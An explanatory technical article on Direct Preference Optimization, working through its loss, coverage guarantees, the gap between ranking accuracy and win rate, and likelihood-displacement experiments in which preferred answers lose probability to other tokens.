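# Why training on the likelihood of preferred responses diverges from what language models generate

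## How a preference loss scores a response and how a model writes one

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. A person or a second model compares two responses to the same prompt and marks one as better. Training then makes responses like the preferred ones more likely. The established method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a separate reward model on the comparisons, then has the language model write responses and adjusts it towards those with high reward. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues showed that a single loss on the stored comparisons could replace both steps. Their method, DPO, needs no separate reward model, and the language model writes no responses during training.

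DPO and the methods modelled on it train on pairs of finished responses to a prompt, one preferred and one dispreferred, and widen the gap between the scores the model gives them. Users see only the text, which the model generates piece by piece, each piece depending on the ones before it. The gap can widen while this text stays the same or gets worse. How this happens depends on how a model assigns a probability to a response and what the DPO loss does with that probability.

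### From next tokens to whole responses

A language model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole response $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ follows from the chain rule of probability:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

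If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, each given the tokens before it, the response has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. Since no factor exceeds 1, long responses have tiny probabilities. For example, 200 tokens at 0.7 each give about $10^{-31}$. Practitioners therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Because the probabilities are so small, any two particular long responses, however good, account for almost none of the model's total probability, and nearly all of it belongs to text that appears in no dataset.

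To score a stored response, a program feeds the prompt and the entire response to the model and reads off, at each position, the probability of the next token in the stored text. This is called teacher forcing. The program scores each token given the prompt and the stored tokens before it, even where the model would have written something else. Suppose the response opens with a word the model would choose one time in a hundred. Teacher forcing still scores every later word as a continuation of that opening, and training adjusts the probabilities of those words in that context, although the model reaches it only one time in a hundred when it generates its own response.

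To write a response, a decoding procedure picks one token using the model's probabilities, appends it, and repeats with the longer text as context. Sampling picks at random in proportion to the probabilities. A temperature $T$ sharpens or flattens them first, by raising each to the power $1/T$ and rescaling, so that at $T = 0.5$ a 60/40 choice becomes roughly 69/31. At temperature 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. Greedy decoding can miss the most probable response. For example, the first token might be A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the best continuation might have probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. The greedy choice, A, then leads to a response with probability 0.30 and misses one with probability 0.36.

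The DPO loss is the same whatever decoder the model later uses, but the generated text depends on the decoder. Rafailov and colleagues trained a DPO model on Reddit summaries and had it summarize news articles. GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to those in the news dataset 36% of the time at temperature 0 and 31% at temperature 0.25.

### The DPO loss

RLHF starts from a reward $r(x, y)$, a number for how good a response is, and looks for the model $\pi$ that maximizes

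$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the language model from before preference training. The copy is usually taken after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate given responses. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses that $\pi$ writes. It measures how far the trained model has moved from the reference model, and a larger $\beta$ penalizes that movement more. Because the average is over the model's own responses, the penalty applies to anything the model might write.

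This problem has a known exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta} \,\big/\, Z(x)$$

The optimal model takes the reference probabilities and tilts them towards high reward. $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses that makes the result add up to 1, and computing it for a language model is hopelessly expensive. The trick in DPO is to solve for the reward instead:

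$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta\,\big(\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

To connect rewards with labels, DPO assumes the Bradley–Terry model, under which a rater prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Only the difference of two rewards enters. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels. Now replace $\pi^*$ by the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and write $s(y)$ for $\beta$ times the logarithm of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. This is the implicit reward of a response. Maximizing the likelihood of the labels then means minimizing

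$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)\big]$$

The difference inside $\sigma$ is the reward margin. By the chain rule the implicit reward is a sum over tokens:

$$s(y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

A response's implicit reward adds up, over its tokens, the log of how much more likely training has made each one, given the prompt and the response's preceding tokens (teacher forcing). Longer responses have more terms in this sum, so some later methods divide it by the number of tokens, which is called length normalization. The gradient of the loss pushes the log-probability of the preferred response up and that of the dispreferred response down. It gives most weight to pairs in which the dispreferred response has the higher implicit reward, and hardly any to pairs in which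 the preferred response is ahead by a wide margin.

The cancellation of $Z(x)$ makes DPO cheap. It also removes the only term in which responses outside the pair appeared.

### One pair, worked through

In this example, $\beta = 1$ and everything the model could write falls into three groups: the preferred response, the dispreferred response, and all other responses. Their probabilities are 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40 under the reference model, and 0.10, 0.01 and 0.89 after training. The probabilities for the pair are unrealistically large to make the arithmetic easier to follow.

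Before training, both implicit rewards are 0, so the margin is 0 and the loss is $\log 2 = 0.693$. After training, the implicit rewards are $\log(0.10/0.30) = -1.10$ for the preferred response and $\log(0.01/0.30) = -3.40$ for the rejected one, so the margin is 2.30 and the loss is 0.095. The loss has fallen sharply even though the preferred response is a third as likely as it was and the model writes something outside the pair 89% of the time. The implicit reward of that other text, which no rater looked at, has risen to $\log(0.89/0.40) = 0.80$, well above the preferred response's.

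The loss depends only on the ratio of 0.10 to 0.01, compared with the corresponding ratio under the reference model. Probabilities of 0.657 for the preferred response, 0.066 for the dispreferred one and 0.277 for the rest give the same ratio and so the same loss. A model with a freely adjustable score for each of these three groups would reach those probabilities, because the gradient raises the preferred response's score, lowers the dispreferred one's by the same amount and leaves the rest unchanged. But a language model's responses share parameters, so a step that lowers the probability of one response can also lower that of a similar one. The probability of preferred responses can therefore fall while the loss improves, though the loss doesn't require this. Such a fall is called likelihood displacement, and how often it happens has to be measured by experiment.

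### What the derivation guarantees

Under ideal conditions, the model that minimizes the DPO loss is the one that maximizes the RLHF objective. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) showed that this holds even if human preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, as long as a best Bradley–Terry fit with finite rewards exists and RLHF uses it as the reward. But the ideal conditions include data that cover all responses and give true preference probabilities, while real datasets cover only some responses and give a few labels in place of probabilities.

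Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example of incomplete coverage much like the one above. The reference model gives equal probability to three responses, but the data contain only two of them. Any model with the right ratio between the probabilities of those two is a global minimum of the loss, whatever probability it gives the third. The loss therefore has infinitely many global minima, and only one is the optimum of the original objective.

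Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) proved a theorem to this effect in *The Importance of Online Data*. If the implicit reward matches the true reward with mean squared error $\varepsilon$ on responses drawn from the reference model, DPO falls short of the optimum by at most the order of $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $C$ bounds how much more likely any model could make any response than the reference model does. If some response has no coverage at all, $C$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Their counterexample again has three responses, and the reference model gives the third a probability of zero. If the implicit rewards of the other two are each too low by $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, their probabilities add up to less than 1, and the missing share, $1 - e^{-\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\beta}$, has to go to the third response. With $\sqrt{\varepsilon} = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the model writes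 the third response 63% of the time, and its KL divergence from the reference model is infinite.

A language model gives every string some probability, so $C$ is never infinite in practice. But a response with probability $10^{-31}$ under the reference model makes $C$ at least $10^{31}$, and a bound that large is useless. Song and colleagues argue that the folklore equating DPO with RLHF assumes an implicit reward that is accurate for every response, which no supervised learner achieves. In their analysis, RLHF needs weaker coverage because it measures the KL penalty on text that the current model has just written. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, write that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimum, not during training.

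There is some experimental support for this. Song and colleagues added a KL penalty to DPO, estimated from fresh samples of the model's own output, with no new labels. They trained Pythia 1.4B, a small 2023 model, to summarize Reddit posts. The KL divergence from the reference model fell from 44.9 under plain DPO to 27.1, and the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the dataset's summaries rose from 42% to 46%. The gain in win rate is modest given the spread of about 2.5 points between training runs, but the drop in KL divergence is far larger than its own spread.

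Scarce labels cause a different problem. If raters prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ 80% of the time and the dataset records that proportion, the DPO loss is lowest at a margin of $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$. Most datasets record only one label per pair, so the observed preference is 100% and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows without limit, for any $\beta$. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues showed this with three possible responses and one recorded comparison per pair, where one response beat both others. DPO moved all the probability to the winner no matter how strong they made the regularization. They suggest that RLHF is less affected in practice because its reward model underfits such labels, which keeps the rewards finite.

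Their remedy, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), replaces the logarithmic loss by a squared error with a fixed target for the margin:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $h$ is the reward margin without its factor $\beta$, which is the log-ratio of the preferred response's probability to its reference probability minus the same log-ratio for the dispreferred response, and $\tau$ corresponds to $\beta$. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that the square discourages the log-ratio of the two responses from moving far from its value under the reference model, whereas the minimum of the DPO loss on a finite dataset lacks this property. The square stops the margin from growing without bound, but it does not constrain the text outside the pair. *Preference as Reward, Maximum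 Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes this limit in both losses, which control the ratio between the two probabilities but let each one drift from the reference model. In the worked example with $\tau = 1$, the target margin is 0.5. Probabilities of 0.0165 for the preferred response and 0.01 for the dispreferred one meet this target almost exactly, but the model still writes something else 97% of the time.

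In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) would narrow the guarantee further. They argue that the two methods are equivalent only when the RLHF optimum gives the preferred response the higher probability. This condition fails if the reference model favours the dispreferred response too strongly for the reward to overturn. With a reward difference of 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, for example, it fails once the reference model makes the dispreferred response about 22,000 times as likely as the preferred one. That is a gap of 10 in log-probability, which is plausible between long responses. The warning about reference models is sound, but the claim about equivalence is harder to accept. The derivation of the DPO loss never uses the condition, and the result of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues makes the two optima coincide with or without it. The condition determines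 whether that shared optimum ranks the pair correctly. Yang and colleagues treat each pair's label as fixed, and with fixed labels DPO does diverge from RLHF, but this is because its loss has no finite minimum, whatever the reference model.

### Measuring the result

Researchers track preference training with several measures that are often confused. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines ranking accuracy as the share in which the trained model gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the dispreferred one. Suppose training raises the probability of a preferred response from 0.01 to 0.02 and lowers that of a dispreferred one from 0.30 to 0.20. The pair counts as correct under reward accuracy because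 the preferred response gained probability and the other lost it, but as wrong under ranking accuracy because the dispreferred response is still ten times as likely. Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more relevant in practice because decoding uses the trained model's probabilities, not their ratio to the reference model's.

Even so, both measures come from teacher-forced scores of stored text. Win rate instead uses text the model writes. A judge compares the model's response to each prompt with one from a fixed comparison model, and the win rate is how often the judge prefers the model's response. AlpacaEval, a widely used version, has 805 instructions and in 2024 used GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and comparison model.

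Judges of this kind tend to choose longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told the comparison model to be concise or to be detailed. Its win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% with the concise prompt and 64.3% with the detailed one. To correct for length, they fit a logistic model that predicts the judge's choice from which model wrote the answer, the difference in length, and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length difference to zero and compute the win rate from the fitted model. The same two prompts gave length-controlled win rates of 41.9% and 51.6%. Across 38 models, the correction raised the correlation with the rankings of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction is partial. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that changing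 only the length a model was told to aim for moved its length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%.

In the worked example, suppose the comparison model is the reference model, the judge always picks the better response, and a tie counts as half a win. The win rate then depends on how good the text outside the pair is, which the other measures miss and the data don't show.

| Model | Preferred | Dispreferred | All other | DPO loss | Win rate if other text is worst | Win rate if other text is best |
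|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.693 | 50% | 50% |
| Trained, as in the example | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.095 | 27% | 76% |
| Trained, with separate scores | 0.657 | 0.066 | 0.277 | 0.095 | 65% | 53% |

Both trained models have the same loss on this pair, with perfect reward accuracy and ranking accuracy. The last column matters because Song and colleagues show that when a dataset contains only mediocre responses, a model that generalizes well should lower the probability of both responses in a pair and move it to better responses that the dataset lacks. A drop in the preferred response's probability therefore doesn't by itself prove that training harmed the model.

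Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that win rate is the simplest evaluation that meets two requirements. The first, preference-consistency, applies when there is one prompt, one possible response from the model and one from its competitor. The evaluation must then rise with the probability that the judge prefers the model's response. The second, prevalence-consistency, applies to mixtures. If a model behaves like model A 70% of the time and like model B 30% of the time, its evaluation must be 70% of A's plus 30% of B's, and the same holds for mixtures of prompts and of competitors. Any model is a mixture of single responses, weighted by how often it writes them, so an evaluation that meets both requirements must be an average, over what the model and its competitor write, of some increasing function of the preference probability. The simplest such function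 is the probability itself, which gives the win rate.

Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy fail prevalence-consistency because they weight responses by their place in a dataset, not by how often the model produces them. The DPO loss fails too, and Zhang and Ranganath conclude that a lower loss need not mean a higher win rate. An update can make the model rank a pair in the dataset more accurately while shifting probability to bad responses outside the dataset. Online training, which samples new pairs from the model throughout training, would remove that fault. A lower loss would still not guarantee a higher win rate, because the loss would measure how well the implicit reward predicts the judge's labels, and a model can predict those labels well while writing text that the judge dislikes.

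The argument is persuasive about stored-text measures, but its "only" depends on requiring prevalence-consistency. That requirement amounts to demanding an average, so it excludes by definition measures of variety or of the worst thing a model might write. The usefulness of a win rate also depends on its judge and its comparison model. Even the right measure for evaluation can be hard to train on. Zhang and Ranganath trained Pythia 2.8B, another small 2023 model, directly for win rate in several ways, on datasets including Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues. With the weakest KL penalty, RLHF using a learned reward model won 70% of comparisons against the starting model. When they replaced the learned reward with the judge used for evaluation, the figure dropped to 42%. Across all their runs, the amount by which training lowered the loss predicted the win rate better than the choice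 of objective did.

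## Released chat models that still rank the worse answer higher

The DPO loss raises the probability of a preferred response relative to the dispreferred one. In 2024 Chen and colleagues tested whether finished chat models assign a higher probability to the better response of a pair, using downloadable models released in 2023 or early 2024. Their main test used the validation pairs of AlpacaFarm, a dataset in which four people judged each pair. The table gives the ranking accuracy of four models and the range that Chen and colleagues calculated for a model that had optimized its training objective perfectly.

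| Model | Preference training | Ranking accuracy | Idealized | Length-normalized | Idealized, length-normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | DPO | 42% | 90–100% | 54% | 86–100% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | DPO | 42% | 91–100% | 53% | 87–100% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | RLHF | 40% | 67–100% | 54% | 73–97% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | RLHF | 40% | 91–100% | 53% | 87–100% |

Random guessing would score 50%. The models score below that on raw probability and slightly above it on average log-probability per token.

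Preference training hardly changed how the models ranked responses. On AlpacaFarm, Zephyr scored 41.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 42.1% after DPO, and Tulu 2 went from 41.9% to 42.1%. Neither model trained on AlpacaFarm, but Zephyr did no better on UltraFeedback, the source of its DPO pairs. It put four responses in the right order for 1.5% of prompts before DPO and 1.8% after, compared with 4% by chance.

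### What perfect training would achieve

The idealized figures come from a formula for the best possible model. Let $\alpha$ be the share of raters who prefer $y_w$. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and the data contain the true $\alpha$, the optimum of both DPO and RLHF satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

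Perfect training therefore multiplies the reference model's odds of $y_w$ over the worse answer by a fixed factor. If three of four raters prefer $y_w$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is $3^{10}$, or about 59,000. This is a shift of about 11 nats (one nat is a factor of about 2.7). If the reference model favors the worse answer by more than this factor, even a perfectly trained model still ranks it higher.

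Chen and colleagues calculated an idealized ranking accuracy by applying this factor to every pair and counting how many came out in the right order. Unanimous votes would make the factor infinite, so they set $\alpha$ to 0.999 for those pairs. They didn't know $\beta$ for every model, so they tried five values from 0.01 to 10. The released models' ranking accuracies were 19 to 59 percentage points below the median of the five results.

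These idealized figures look too high. At $\beta = 10$ a unanimous vote only doubles the odds. Zephyr's SFT model misranks 58% of the pairs, so an idealized accuracy of 90% would mean that in almost half of all pairs it makes the dispreferred response more likely, but by no more than a factor of two. That is implausible, because whole responses usually differ in probability by many orders of magnitude. The length-normalized version has the further fault of applying a shift derived for whole responses to a per-token average, so a modest majority is enough to reverse most errors. Four votes are also weak evidence for $\alpha = 0.999$. If each rater had an 80% chance of preferring $y_w$, all four would agree on it 41% of the time, and the correct shift at $\beta = 0.1$ would be 14 nats, not the 69 that Chen and colleagues used.

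Yang and colleagues estimate a far lower ceiling: for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model, even the RLHF optimum at $\beta = 0.1$ misranks 45.5% of training pairs. Their estimate, in contrast, seems too low. The average shift in their calculation is 0.20 nats, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.02. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater would choose the better response only 50.5% of the time at that difference, so the calculation implies that the labels are little better than random. The true ceiling probably lies between the two estimates. With $\beta$ at 0.1 or below, which is common in practice, and with raters who mostly agree, it should still be well above 42%.

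### Why the loss can fall while the order stays wrong

Much of the explanation is in the loss itself. Suppose the reference model favours the dispreferred response by $c$ nats, and the trained model favours the preferred one by $d$ nats. The reward margin is then $\beta(d + c)$, so the DPO loss on the pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(d + c)\big)$$

The trained model ranks the pair correctly when $d$ is at least zero. Since the loss falls as $d$ grows, this happens exactly when the loss is at most $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$. Every pair starts at a loss of 0.693, whatever its $c$. The table shows how far the loss must fall at $\beta = 0.1$ and the pair's weight in the gradient when the order flips. That weight starts at 0.5 and cannot exceed 1.

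| Reference model's error $c$ | Loss needed for the right order | Gradient weight at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| 10 nats | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| 50 nats | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 100 nats | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |

Errors of 50 nats are common. Yang and colleagues found that the reference model's log-ratio had a standard deviation of 47 nats across their training pairs, even though Llama-3-8B-Instruct had generated the responses itself.

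If a pair has $c = 50$ and training shrinks the gap to 20 nats, the reward margin is 0.1 × 30 = 3 and the loss is 0.049, a fourteenth of its starting value. The pair is correct by reward accuracy but wrong by ranking accuracy, because the dispreferred response is still $e^{20}$, or about 500 million, times as likely as the preferred one. The gradient weight has dropped to 0.047, so the pair has little further influence on training. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call this "premature satisfaction".

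To see how often DPO corrects misranked pairs, Chen and colleagues used it to train GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of dialogues with human preference labels. They trained each model with three random seeds and followed 1,000 of the training pairs, sorted by whether the reference model and the current model ranked them correctly. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, the loss fell steadily, but fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs had been corrected when the loss on held-out data reached its minimum. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after that point, when the model was overfitting. Most of the pairs that the best checkpoint ranked correctly were ones the reference model had already ranked correctly. Because the model was trained on these pairs, a failure to generalize to new data can't explain the results.

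The pairs that are hardest to flip illustrate a large $c$. In one HH-RLHF dialogue, a user who has been asking about VPN services says he will check a review site. The preferred response is a long paragraph of advice on choosing a VPN, and the dispreferred one is "You're welcome." The Pythia reference model gives the short reply a log-probability 458 nats higher. At $\beta = 0.1$, the loss would have to fall to about $10^{-20}$ to flip the pair. The actual loss at the best checkpoint, averaged over three seeds, was 3.05, well above the starting value of 0.693, so the reward margin had turned negative too. The same is true of the other two hard pairs that Chen and colleagues print, which have losses of 2.2 and 0.95. The theorem explains why a pair can remain misranked after its loss has fallen, but not why training raised the loss on these three.

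### Whether a wrong order is a failure

The VPN pair also shows why low ranking accuracy is weak evidence that a model is bad. "You're welcome." is a single short string, but advice on VPNs can be worded in countless ways. A model could write "You're welcome." 1% of the time and good advice the other 99%, spread evenly over a trillion wordings. Each wording would then have a probability of about $10^{-12}$, so the model would rank all of them below the short reply. Its ranking accuracy on such pairs would be zero, although its output would nearly always be good.

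Length produces this effect across whole datasets. Raters tend to prefer longer responses, which usually have lower raw probabilities, so raw probability counts against the preferred response in many pairs. This is probably why the scores are below 50%. On Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset built from Reddit posts, Zephyr's ranking accuracy was 23% on raw probability and 43% after length normalization. Chen and colleagues report both versions but warn that the normalized one may mean little in practice because it is unclear how to sample text from length-normalized probabilities. *SimPO*, a method that trains on the normalized score, is a response to the same mismatch.

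Length can't be the whole explanation, because the normalized scores are close to chance too. In *RewardBench* (2024), a test of how well models pick the better of two responses, the preferred responses are about as long as the dispreferred ones or shorter. Ten DPO models all did clearly worse on it when scored by their own probabilities than when scored relative to their reference models. In *RM-Bench* (2024), a similar test, DPO models trained on four different datasets scored between 44.6% and 54.4% without the reference model. The preference information is in how training changed the model's probabilities, and it is largely obscured when the trained model's probabilities are used alone.

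A model that fits the objective exactly can still rank the worse answer higher. If the reference model's errors are typically tens of nats, the correct shift, such as the 11 nats for a three-to-one preference, leaves many pairs in the wrong order. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adds that high reward accuracy doesn't establish that the generated text improved.

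Chen and colleagues say they do not advocate ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. They study it because many preference methods are designed to improve it. Their results refute the common assumption that preference training makes a model assign higher probability to better responses than to worse ones, but they don't show that Zephyr or Llama 2 Chat writes bad answers.

### Newer models, and attempts to correct the order

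In 2024, Yuan and colleagues found much the same pattern in three versions of Llama-3-8B: the base model, the SFT model and one trained with SimPO. They tested each on the UltraFeedback training pairs. Later training made misranking less frequent, but even the SimPO model gave the dispreferred response the higher probability in about 45% of pairs. Raw probability isn't quite a fair test of SimPO, which optimizes the per-token average, but a stronger reference model still doesn't eliminate misranking.

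Pairs sampled from the model itself have smaller ranking errors to correct. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) compared UltraFeedback's original responses, which came from other models, with the trained model's own responses to the same prompts. The reference log-ratios of the self-generated pairs had less spread and an average closer to zero. By the theorem, the ranking of such pairs flips after a smaller drop in loss. But the 47-nat spread that Yang and colleagues measured also comes from self-generated pairs, so their log-ratios can still vary widely.

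If misranking matters for the output, correcting more pairs should improve it. Several groups have changed the loss to do this. Yuan and colleagues keep the DPO loss but replace the reference model's log-ratio with zero wherever that model assigns the dispreferred response a higher likelihood. If $\beta = 1$ and the dispreferred response leads by 3 nats under the reference model and 1 nat under the current model, DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.12. Their version gives it 0.73, and the weight stays above 0.5 until the order is right. They report an average relative improvement of 41% over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts that is also judged by a model.

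Yang and colleagues instead add an extra margin that each pair must exceed. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this raised the length-controlled win rate from 25.1% under DPO to 26.6%, and the Arena-Hard win rate from 28.9% to 32.6%. The gain was larger when they deliberately weakened the reference model by first fine-tuning it on the dispreferred responses from 20% to 40% of the dataset. With those reference models, DPO reached length-controlled win rates of 15% to 17%, and their method reached 24% to 28%. Many pairs under DPO improved relative to the reference model but stayed in the wrong order, whereas most pairs under their method ended up in the right order.

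They also tested the clipping that Yuan and colleagues use, which reached a length-controlled win rate of 23.9%, against 34.0% for their own margin. A newer judge scored this comparison, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Both methods target misranked pairs, so the ten-point gap suggests that the gains don't come only from correcting the order.

*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, 2026) adds a penalty to the loss only when the current model still assigns the dispreferred response a higher probability than the preferred one. The penalty applies to a third response, which the reference model generates by greedy decoding. With it, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 41.8% under DPO to 46.4% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and from 66.9% to 78.2% on Gemma-2-9B-it. But Sun chose the settings by their scores on the same benchmark,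 which biases these results upward. Sun also did not test applying the penalty to every pair, so the gain may come from penalizing the third response and have little to do with misranking.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) also succeeded with the opposite approach in *FocalPO*, which gives less weight to pairs the model gets wrong and focuses on those it gets right. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct the length-controlled win rate rose from 48.2% under DPO to 54.7%, and on Mistral-7B from 20.6% to 22.5%. When they put more weight on the wrong pairs, the model did worse than under DPO. They cite Chen and colleagues as motivation, but by "wrong" they mean that the dispreferred response has the higher implicit reward. A pair can be right in that sense and still be misranked by probability, like the example above whose gap shrank from 50 nats to 20. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Extra weight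 may help on pairs that are already moving in the right direction and hurt on pairs that are not, some of which may be mislabeled.

### When ranking accuracy and win rate part ways

Chen and colleagues also measured directly whether a model that ranks responses more accurately writes better ones. During one epoch of DPO on Pythia 2.8B, they had successive checkpoints respond to 500 prompts from the training set and asked GPT-4 to compare the responses with the reference model's. Early on, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. As the weights moved further from their initial values, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. The test loss was still falling then, so this was not overfitting in the usual sense, and someone watching only the loss would have kept training.

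In a second experiment they varied the pull of the reference model. With $c$ and $d$ defined as before, they multiplied $c$ by a number $\gamma$, so that the loss became

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(d + \gamma c)\big)$$

Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives ordinary DPO, and $\gamma = 0$ removes the reference model. The loss must now fall to $-\log\sigma(\beta\gamma c)$ before the model ranks the pair correctly. For a pair with $c = 50$ and $\beta = 0.1$, halving $\gamma$ from 1 raises this threshold from 0.0067 to 0.079, and at $\gamma = 0$ it is 0.693. Chen and colleagues trained models at nine values of $\gamma$ from 0 to 2. Again, the two measures rose together among models whose weights had stayed close to their initial values and moved in opposite directions among models whose weights had changed more. At $\gamma$ of 1.25 or more, where the reference model counts for more than in DPO, the two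 measures trended together.

Chen and colleagues suspect that pushing the reward margin too far damages the general writing ability a model acquires before preference training, but their experiments don't test this. The experiments cover one small model, one dataset and one judge, and with 500 prompts a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2 points. Ranking accuracy also rose only modestly during ordinary DPO, so the curves show the win rate against small changes in accuracy.

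Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) later found a related trade-off between reward accuracy and text quality in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback with extra labels marking which of two preferences is stronger. When every pair appeared equally often in these comparisons, the model reached the highest reward accuracy on test pairs, about 8 points above the nearest baseline. When stronger preferences appeared more often, reward accuracy was lower but the generated text was better. Their explanation is that higher accuracy on weak preferences can mean lower accuracy on strong ones. Ranking accuracy can mislead in the same way, because it counts a pair of nearly equal responses as much as a pair in which one response is terrible.

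Neither measure captures probability that moves to responses outside the pair. Zhang and Ranganath show that this can happen even when all training pairs come from the starting model's own output and the labels are free of noise. In their example, the DPO loss can improve while the model comes to generate mostly a third response that is far worse than both responses in the pair.

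## A model trained to prefer "No" over "Never" starts saying "Yes"

The DPO loss can fall while the preferred response becomes less likely, as in the worked example with three groups of responses. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this likelihood displacement and studied where the lost probability goes. By their definition, it occurs when training lowers both the loss on a dataset and the average log-probability of the dataset's preferred responses.

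Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, such as the same answer in other words, and catastrophic if those responses are much worse, such as an answer with the opposite meaning.

Other researchers had already noticed the fall in the likelihood of preferred responses and attributed it to factors such as limited model capacity, large numbers of examples, long responses or the SFT stage. Razin and colleagues showed that it happens without any of these.

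### One prompt and one-token answers

The experiment used three open models released in 2024, OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. Each training run used a single prompt with two possible answers, each one token long. The prompts came from Persona, a dataset of statements that express or reject a trait, in this case the belief that the ends justify the means. Each prompt asked the model whether it would say the statement. When the model was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the statement always expressed the trait, so answering "Yes" would endorse it.

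Razin and colleagues first used a light round of SFT to teach the models to answer such prompts with "No", "Never", "Maybe" or "Perhaps", chosen at random, and the opposite prompts with words like "Yes" and "Sure". They then ran 100 steps of DPO on one random prompt, with $\beta = 0.1$. For each setting, they repeated this with ten prompts and discarded runs in which the loss ever rose, which left at least five runs.

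The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability between any two steps, averaged over runs. The last column gives the average change in that probability from the start of DPO to step 100. Where that figure is missing, the column shows how often the preferred token was among the three tokens whose probability rose most.

| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Largest fall | Notable gainers with another meaning | Preferred token after 100 steps |
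|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | none | up 0.18 |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes | in the top three in 1 of 8 runs |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | none | up 0.71 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah | up 0.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | none | in the top three in no run |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never | up 0.86 |

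The preferred token's probability fell at some point in every setting, even when the two answers were opposites. Where the lost probability went depended on how similar the answers were. In models trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", it went to other spellings, such as "yes" with a space in front, which is a separate token. When the two answers meant nearly the same thing, some of it went to tokens with a different or opposite meaning.

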